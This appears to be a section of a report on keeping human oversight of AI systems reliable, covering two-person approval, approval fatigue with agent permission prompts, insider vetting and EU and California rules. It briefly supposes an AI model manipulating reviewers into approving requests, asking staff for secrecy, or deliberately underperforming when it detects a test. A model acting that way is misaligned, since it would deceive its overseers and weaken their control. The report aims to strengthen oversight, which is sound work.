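The ETH Zurich trial found that employees can collectively detect attacks by reporting suspicious messages. A reporting button seems to increase the number they report. Reporting must be quick, and people must be willing to report even after making a mistake.

Cloudflare's staff began reporting the messages about a minute after receiving them. Nine minutes after the attack began, the security team had warned the whole company. More than 90% of what staff report turns out to be harmless, but the company never discourages them from reporting too much. It did not reprimand the three employees who had entered their passwords.

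Reporting is more reliable for limiting an attack than for preventing one. Cloudflare took 48 minutes from the first messages to finish resetting the stolen passwords, though it was also watching for compromised accounts and suspending them during that time. Even this fast response might not have been enough without security keys.

It is plausible that not punishing people who were deceived helps, but the idea has been little tested. Cloudflare credits its blame-free culture with helping, but has no comparison with a harsher company. The warning emails in the 2024 Swiss trial reduced mistakes, but that result is about whether people fall for a message, not whether they admit it afterwards. If a reviewer wrongly approves an agent's request, admitting it early may be the only way to get the action reversed in time.

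### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a sensitive action goes ahead only if two authorised people agree. Someone who deceives, bribes or threatens one of them still needs the other's approval.

Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models. At least one would need the highest level of clearance, and software would enforce the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither could act alone. Two authorised people would also have to be present at all times in the secure areas. US government guidance quoted in the draft suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion less likely.

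#### How shared mistakes weaken the second approval

Suppose each approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability *p* = 0.05. A rule requiring two approvals looks strong because, if the approvers' mistakes are independent, both accept a bad request with probability *p*² = 0.0025, or once in 400 bad requests.

Mistakes are rarely independent. Let *X* be 1 if the first approver makes a mistake and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* in the same way for the second. The probability that both make a mistake is the average value of *XY*, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. With a correlation of *r* between the two, the covariance is *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), so:

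P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

With *r* = 0.3, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, nearly seven times the figure for independent mistakes.

| Correlation between mistakes | Both approvers accept a bad request |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 138 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 38 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

In the last row, the second approver adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.3, the second person has about a one in three chance of accepting a bad request that the first has accepted, instead of one in 20. These correlations are illustrations, and an organisation would have to measure its own by giving pairs of reviewers the same planted bad requests.

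Two approvers could make the same mistake for several ordinary reasons. They may have attended the same briefing, which left out a relevant fact. They may read the same AI-written summary of an agent's work, so one misleading sentence can fool both. A junior reviewer may see that a senior one has already approved and assume there is nothing to find. Both may be in a hurry near a launch date.

A manipulator who knows about the rule would presumably try to mislead both people. Deception through a shared source is therefore a bigger worry than two random lapses of attention.

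#### What hospitals found

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines, so they are the best place to see how such rules work in practice. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 relevant studies and considered three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

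*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double-checking. This 29% reduction amounts to less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers who made the comparison questioned whether it mattered clinically.

A larger study suggests why the benefit is so hard to find. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, 3,563 of which required a double-check. Nurses completed some form of double-check for 93.5% of these, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the expected dose.

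Double-checking had no significant association with errors where the rules required it. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the rules did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have paid more attention when they had decided that a check was worthwhile. But these checks were not randomly assigned, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways.

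The study is good evidence against routine checks in which the second person hears the answer first. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few. Westbrook also worked on the 2019 review, so the two publications are not entirely independent sources.

Sometimes two people discuss a mistake and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error.

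Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies. Ten of them examined what affects nurses' adherence to double-checking rules. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and having no second nurse available. The review also cites earlier work suggesting that each checker may rely on the other to be careful, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

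The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety organisation, still defends using double checks selectively, though its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agrees that good studies are scarce. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend reserving the checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them properly.

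For AI oversight, the hospital findings suggest that approvers should work from the original logs and record their verdicts before seeing each other's. A junior reviewer could give an opinion first. These measures should make reviewers less likely to make the same mistakes, but they come from experience with medicines, and reviewing an agent's code is a different task.

### Approval fatigue

Two-person approval also fails if each person catches very little. Someone who has to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, may start accepting them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

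Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests, compared with 93% in its earlier account. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic hired a research company to run an experiment on how 1,053 paid testers responded to an unsafe request.

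The testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose data an agent might delete. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automated check. The result probably exaggerates how careless a trained safety reviewer would be, but the decline over a session is a warning for anyone who works through a long approval queue.

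At this level of accuracy, a second approver would help very little. Two people who each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands would both miss about 75% of them even if their mistakes were independent. An organisation would gain more by helping one reviewer pay attention than by adding a second inattentive reviewer.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so 110 got past both. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A tired person and an automated check can therefore be prone to miss the same commands, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous than others.

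An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of the 52 real unauthorised actions, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Apollo Research later tested the check with attacks designed to defeat it, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

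It may be better to ask human reviewers fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that people were still reading. Shorter explanations might help too, since limiting the length and speed of AI messages removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters in the persuasion experiments.

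Frequent interruptions can also lead people to abandon a control. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off Claude Code's permission requests or told it not to ask again about certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Oversight staff should not be able to switch off a control alone, but if a company's approval process is so slow that everyone wants to avoid it, somebody will eventually get permission to switch it off.

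### Oversight rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union has written several of these ideas into law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

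Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a security camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Separate verification addresses the weakness that Westbrook and colleagues found in hospitals, although it may be hard to enforce if both people look at the same screen.

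These duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Most systems in use before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

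The amendments also weakened a more general duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support staff in developing that literacy.

Requiring people to be aware of automation bias may achieve little, since flawed advice in the Pakistani trial lowered the scores of even the physicians trained in AI. The requirements to give reviewers authority and support may matter more, because reviewers need time to check a request and the power to refuse it.

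The high-risk rules cover particular uses, such as biometric identification, not every capable AI system. They would not generally apply to a reviewer who approves the actions of an AI company's internal coding agents, so for now the company decides how many people must approve a request and what they must check.

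## Vetting, support and monitoring of oversight staff

Security keys and access limits do little against a reviewer who has decided to help a manipulator, because the reviewer has a valid key and needs the access for the job. Organisations that handle nuclear weapons try to reduce this risk by checking, supporting and monitoring the people they trust, and AI companies have begun to do the same. There is little good evidence on how well these measures work. Screening everyone for spies is especially ineffective because it would flag far more loyal staff than spies.

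### What personnel measures add

Identity and access checks do not catch an evaluator who has been paid to leave a dangerous result out of a report. The login is real, the evaluator is authorized to write the report, and a phone call would confirm who sent it. The same is true if the evaluator was threatened, or was persuaded that the result does not matter. Two-person approval helps only if the second person examines the original results.

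Personnel measures address evaluators' motives. An employer might discover an evaluator's false identity or conflict of interest before granting access, notice later that the evaluator is in trouble, or offer help before a bribe becomes tempting.

Vetting means checking a person's background and circumstances, both before and during their access to sensitive work. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Martin and Mercer, divides measures against insider risk into those taken before trusting someone, those that continue afterwards, and the management systems that support both. Martin and Mercer write that many practices in this field have "little solid basis in evidence".

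### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs one of the most demanding programmes. Its rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, cover people who have access to the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, who work with, guard or transport nuclear explosives, or who know the weaknesses in a shipment's protection.

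Managers can propose vetting for other jobs whose holders could seriously harm national security. They must first analyse the risk and, where practicable, introduce physical or administrative controls that make vetting unnecessary. An AI company that followed this rule would restrict who can copy model weights before asking employees about their private lives.

Everyone in the programme needs a high-level security clearance and must pass several further checks.

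| Check | When it takes place |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's review of behaviour | At the start, then every year |
| Medical assessment and interview with a psychologist | At the start, then every year |
| Psychological test | At the start, then every third year |
| Drug and alcohol tests | At the start, then at random at least once every 12 months |
| Review of the personnel security file | At the start, then every year |
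| Counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph | For designated positions |

The programme looks for people who are ill, drunk or overwhelmed as well as people who are disloyal. Participants must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any behaviour that could make a colleague unreliable. Supervisors watch for signs such as deceit, recurring financial irresponsibility, unusual stress and security violations. Anyone who takes five consecutive days of sick leave must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before resuming normal duties.

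A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately take them off these duties and bar them from the areas that hold the material, even with an escort. The supervisor has 24 hours to tell the responsible official. The rules treat temporary removal as a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and removal alone is not a reason to cut someone's pay. Managers can later reinstate the person, require a step such as treatment, or revoke their certification.

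Someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, they can bring a lawyer, present evidence and question witnesses. They must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify certifying them again. Evidence that they have reformed since the decision does not count, and the judge must resolve any doubt against them. Either side can ask a senior official to review the result.

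These rules describe a procedure but contain no evidence that it prevents theft or sabotage. Measuring its effect would be difficult even with full access to the records. If nobody stole anything from a site in 20 years, that might be because of the programme, because of the guards and locked doors, or because nobody tried.

A wider push for deregulation could also affect the programme's future. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule under which the programme's regulations would expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extended them. It said it would withdraw the rule if it received significant objections by 29 June. The department gave many other regulations only one year, but it gave these five because they help protect its staff, facilities, materials and information.

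### Why screening accuses loyal staff

The polygraph, or lie detector, shows why it is hard to find a few spies by testing everyone. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Research suggests that polygraph screening is less accurate than this.

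The agency has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. With a lower threshold, it catches more spies but also fails more loyal employees.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Only about one in 200 people who fail at the sensitive setting is a spy. The strict setting raises that to about one in 20, but it lets eight of the ten spies pass.

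The same result follows from a general formula. Let *b* be the share of employees who are spies, *s* the share of spies who fail, and *f* the share of loyal employees who fail. Then:

P(spy, given a failed test) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

In the example, *b* is 0.001 and, at the sensitive setting, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16. The probability that someone who fails the test is a spy is therefore 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%. It is this low because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, even though a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee.

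Half the people who failed the test would be spies only if it caught the same eight spies and failed just eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. That would require a false alarm rate 200 times lower.

Testing people again helps, but not enough. If everyone who failed took a second test with the same error rates, and the two results were independent, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because an anxious person may be just as anxious the second time. The National Research Council thought combining different screening methods should help in theory, but found no serious studies of it.

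An oversight team of 200 people may well contain no spies, but about 32 innocent members would still fail at the sensitive setting. Software that flags employees for unusual behaviour has the same problem unless its false alarm rate is extremely low.

Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than in the example. The 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, often mock crimes. Screening questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, are vaguer, and a trained spy may know how to affect the result. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

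Polygraphs may still deter people or prompt confessions, because people believe they work. But managers who share that belief may relax other security measures. The National Research Council advised agencies that kept using polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason for further investigation, not as grounds for action against an employee. Congress directed the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph programme in light of these findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

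### Reporting contacts and limiting exposure

Contact reporting means telling the employer about approaches from foreign officials, competitors or unusually curious strangers. One invitation to write a paid opinion paper may seem harmless, but a security team that hears that five evaluators received similar invitations can recognise a pattern.

The system depends on people being willing and able to report, but employees in MITRE's test left most of the suspicious messages unreported. Benjamin Bishop, the cyber defence contractor, reported his lover but hid that she was a woman. A reporting rule therefore works best for honest people who are still unsure what a new acquaintance wants.

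Staff also need to know what to report. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually quickly, persistent questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep secrets (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). An AI company could ask reviewers to report the same behaviour from an AI system. Otherwise, a reviewer might dismiss an AI agent's request for secrecy as a technical oddity and not tell the security team.

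Rotation limits how long one person works on the same task or with the same colleagues. It could interrupt a slow attempt to recruit a staff member, and a new reviewer might notice something the previous one had come to accept. It could also keep an evaluator from working with one AI system long enough to become attached to it, as Blake Lemoine did with LaMDA. These benefits are plausible inferences, not experimental results. The drawback is that a new reviewer knows less about how the system normally behaves.

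Workload limits have somewhat better support, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission requests became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. This suggests shorter sessions would help, though the experiment did not assign people to different limits. High workload may affect loyalty as well as attention. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the conditions that earlier research has linked to harmful behaviour at work.

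### Help with debt, threats and pressure

Debt was common among the spies in Herbig's study, so an employer could offer staff confidential loans or financial advice. Someone facing blackmail could go to a named person who would temporarily take over their sensitive work and help them contact the police.

People won't ask for either kind of help if they expect to lose their jobs for it. The Human Reliability Program partly addresses this fear by treating temporary removal as a precaution that need not affect pay. It also stores psychological records separately from other medical records and limits who can read them. But an employee who reports a problem may still lose their certification, so some will keep quiet. An AI company could reduce this fear by promising that promptly reporting a debt or threat would not by itself end someone's career.

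Staff also need an independent way to raise concerns, because the person pressuring them may be their manager, or the person being manipulated may be a senior executive whom nobody wants to challenge. O'Neill told Fortune that companies should give others a way to intervene when the boss won't listen, since an executive may already be emotionally invested by the time a security specialist objects. An evaluator whose boss won't listen might go to a board committee or an outside ombudsman.

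#### Does feeling supported reduce insider harm?

Moore and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied "perceived organizational support", the extent to which employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

A survey of insider-threat specialists, one from each organisation, received 23 usable responses. The specialists estimated how supported employees felt and how often employees committed acts such as computer sabotage or theft of information. On average, organisations that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). Fair treatment, measured separately, had a weaker link with misbehaviour (slope −0.35).

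These results are suggestive at best. Moore and colleagues did not choose the organisations at random, and only about a fifth of the respondents answered every question. Each respondent estimated both support and misbehaviour, so someone who disliked their employer might have rated it badly on both. Misbehaviour could also have reduced support, for example if a theft led managers to impose strict rules that made employees feel distrusted. Moore and colleagues accept that the survey does not establish cause and that its results may not apply to other organisations.

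They also built a simulation in which better support reduced the number of incidents and the cost of investigating them. They call some of its assumptions "arguable", and a model that assumes dissatisfied employees cause more harm will predict less harm when fewer employees are dissatisfied. The simulation can help a company think through costs, but it is not separate evidence that support works.

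Better treatment may still be worth trying even if its effect on insider risk is small, because Moore and colleagues cite much stronger evidence that it improves job satisfaction, performance and staff retention.

### What AI companies are doing

AI companies have increased their hiring of counterintelligence staff. Anthropic hired nine people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Ma reports these figures, which Reuters compiled from the data company Revelio Labs, and gives a typical salary range of $200,000 to $500,000.

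Hiring at both companies was about 2.4 times the previous year's. This shows that they take the threat seriously, but a fast-growing company may hire more of every kind of specialist, and the number of new staff does not measure how many spies the companies catch.

Companies are also restricting movement within their offices. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" and puts its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, most employees cannot enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers limit what an insider can see or hear, but an evaluator who works inside the restricted area still has whatever access the job requires.

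Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its staff. In a securities filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and actors backed by foreign states could pressure employees after they joined.

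Companies use such filings to warn investors about what might go wrong, so the warning about pressure is not evidence that pressure has occurred. The statement about false identities is more informative because it describes past attempts, although Constantin does not say how many there were or whether anyone got a job.

Vetting should be better at detecting false identities than at predicting disloyalty. An employer can check an identity document or call a previous workplace using a number it found independently. It has no similar way to check whether an honest new employee will accept a bribe three years later, so vetting at hiring cannot replace later support.

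### Rules on insiders and harmful manipulation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, as the chairs who drafted its safety chapter note in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also address insider risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

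The code's definition of deception includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, such as deliberately doing badly when it detects a test. But a company would have to test separately whether a model can persuade a reviewer to approve a request, because assessing whether it can behave deceptively in a test or manipulate the public would not show this. Anthropic's sabotage risk report covers manipulation inside an organisation, whereas OpenAI's framework focuses on the public.

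The code pays more attention to whether staff can speak up. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include active use of internal reporting channels, surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give regulators information about serious risks. These are examples, and companies don't have to meet all of them. Companies that sign the code also agree to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

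California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. It also protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks from retaliation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. Many oversight staff would qualify for this protection, which could help an evaluator whose manager demands a favourable result but would do little about one who has secretly accepted a bribe.

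### Objections to closer monitoring

#### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Concern about foreign spies can easily turn into suspicion of anyone born abroad, but nationality is a very poor screening test. Security officials can reply that some governments threaten employees' relatives, and that loyalty to another country or cause has become a more common motive among known American spies. Even so, if a company has 500 foreign-born employees and two are spies, treating the whole group as suspects means wrongly suspecting 498 people.

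Apparently neutral tests can have the same effect. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show physical responses on a polygraph that resemble those of liars. A company can reduce unfair suspicion by basing checks on the access a job gives, as the Human Reliability Program does, and applying them to everyone in that job. It could then offer extra help to employees with relatives at risk, without treating those relatives as evidence of disloyalty.

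#### Privacy and trust

The Human Reliability Program asks about medication, mental health, drinking and debt. These questions are easier to justify for someone who handles a nuclear explosive than for someone who reviews software changes. Reviewers with access to dangerous capabilities or model weights may need closer checks than most of their colleagues, but limiting that access first would mean fewer people need them.

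Intrusive checks can also make staff less loyal. Moore and colleagues warn that excessive monitoring and punishment can alienate staff and make insider threats worse. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose highly skilled people who failed a polygraph or feared failing one. An AI company that drove away its best evaluators would have weaker oversight, even if none of the remaining staff were spies.

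Some monitoring is still necessary because a bribed employee will not report the bribe. Recording who copied the model weights or closed an alert is easier to justify than reading private messages, because it concerns the access the company needs to protect. Employees are also more likely to accept monitoring if they know what the company records and can challenge mistakes.

#### Dissent

Oversight staff are paid to object, so a vague loyalty test is especially risky. Under the Human Reliability Program, supervisors must report concerns such as failure to comply with work directives and hostility towards authority. A manager at an AI company could apply either description to an evaluator who refused to approve a model. A false accusation could also get a careful reviewer removed just before a release.

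Security work can also extend to political activity. The American Prospect reported that an Anthropic job posting for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the threats to track, alongside terrorism, crime and spying by foreign states. The posting concerned threats to the company and its employees, and does not show that Anthropic monitors its staff's opinions. But an employee who sympathised with protesters might reasonably hesitate to criticise the company.

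The Human Reliability Program offers a partial remedy. At least two supervisors or managers must agree that someone's behaviour gives good reason for a drug or alcohol test before it takes place, and anyone who loses certification can appeal to a judge. An AI company could likewise require evidence of a specific act before removing an evaluator, and give the decision to someone who has no stake in releasing the model. If the evaluator had to stop work during an investigation, another independent evaluator could take over the review, so that removing one critic would not be enough to get the model released.
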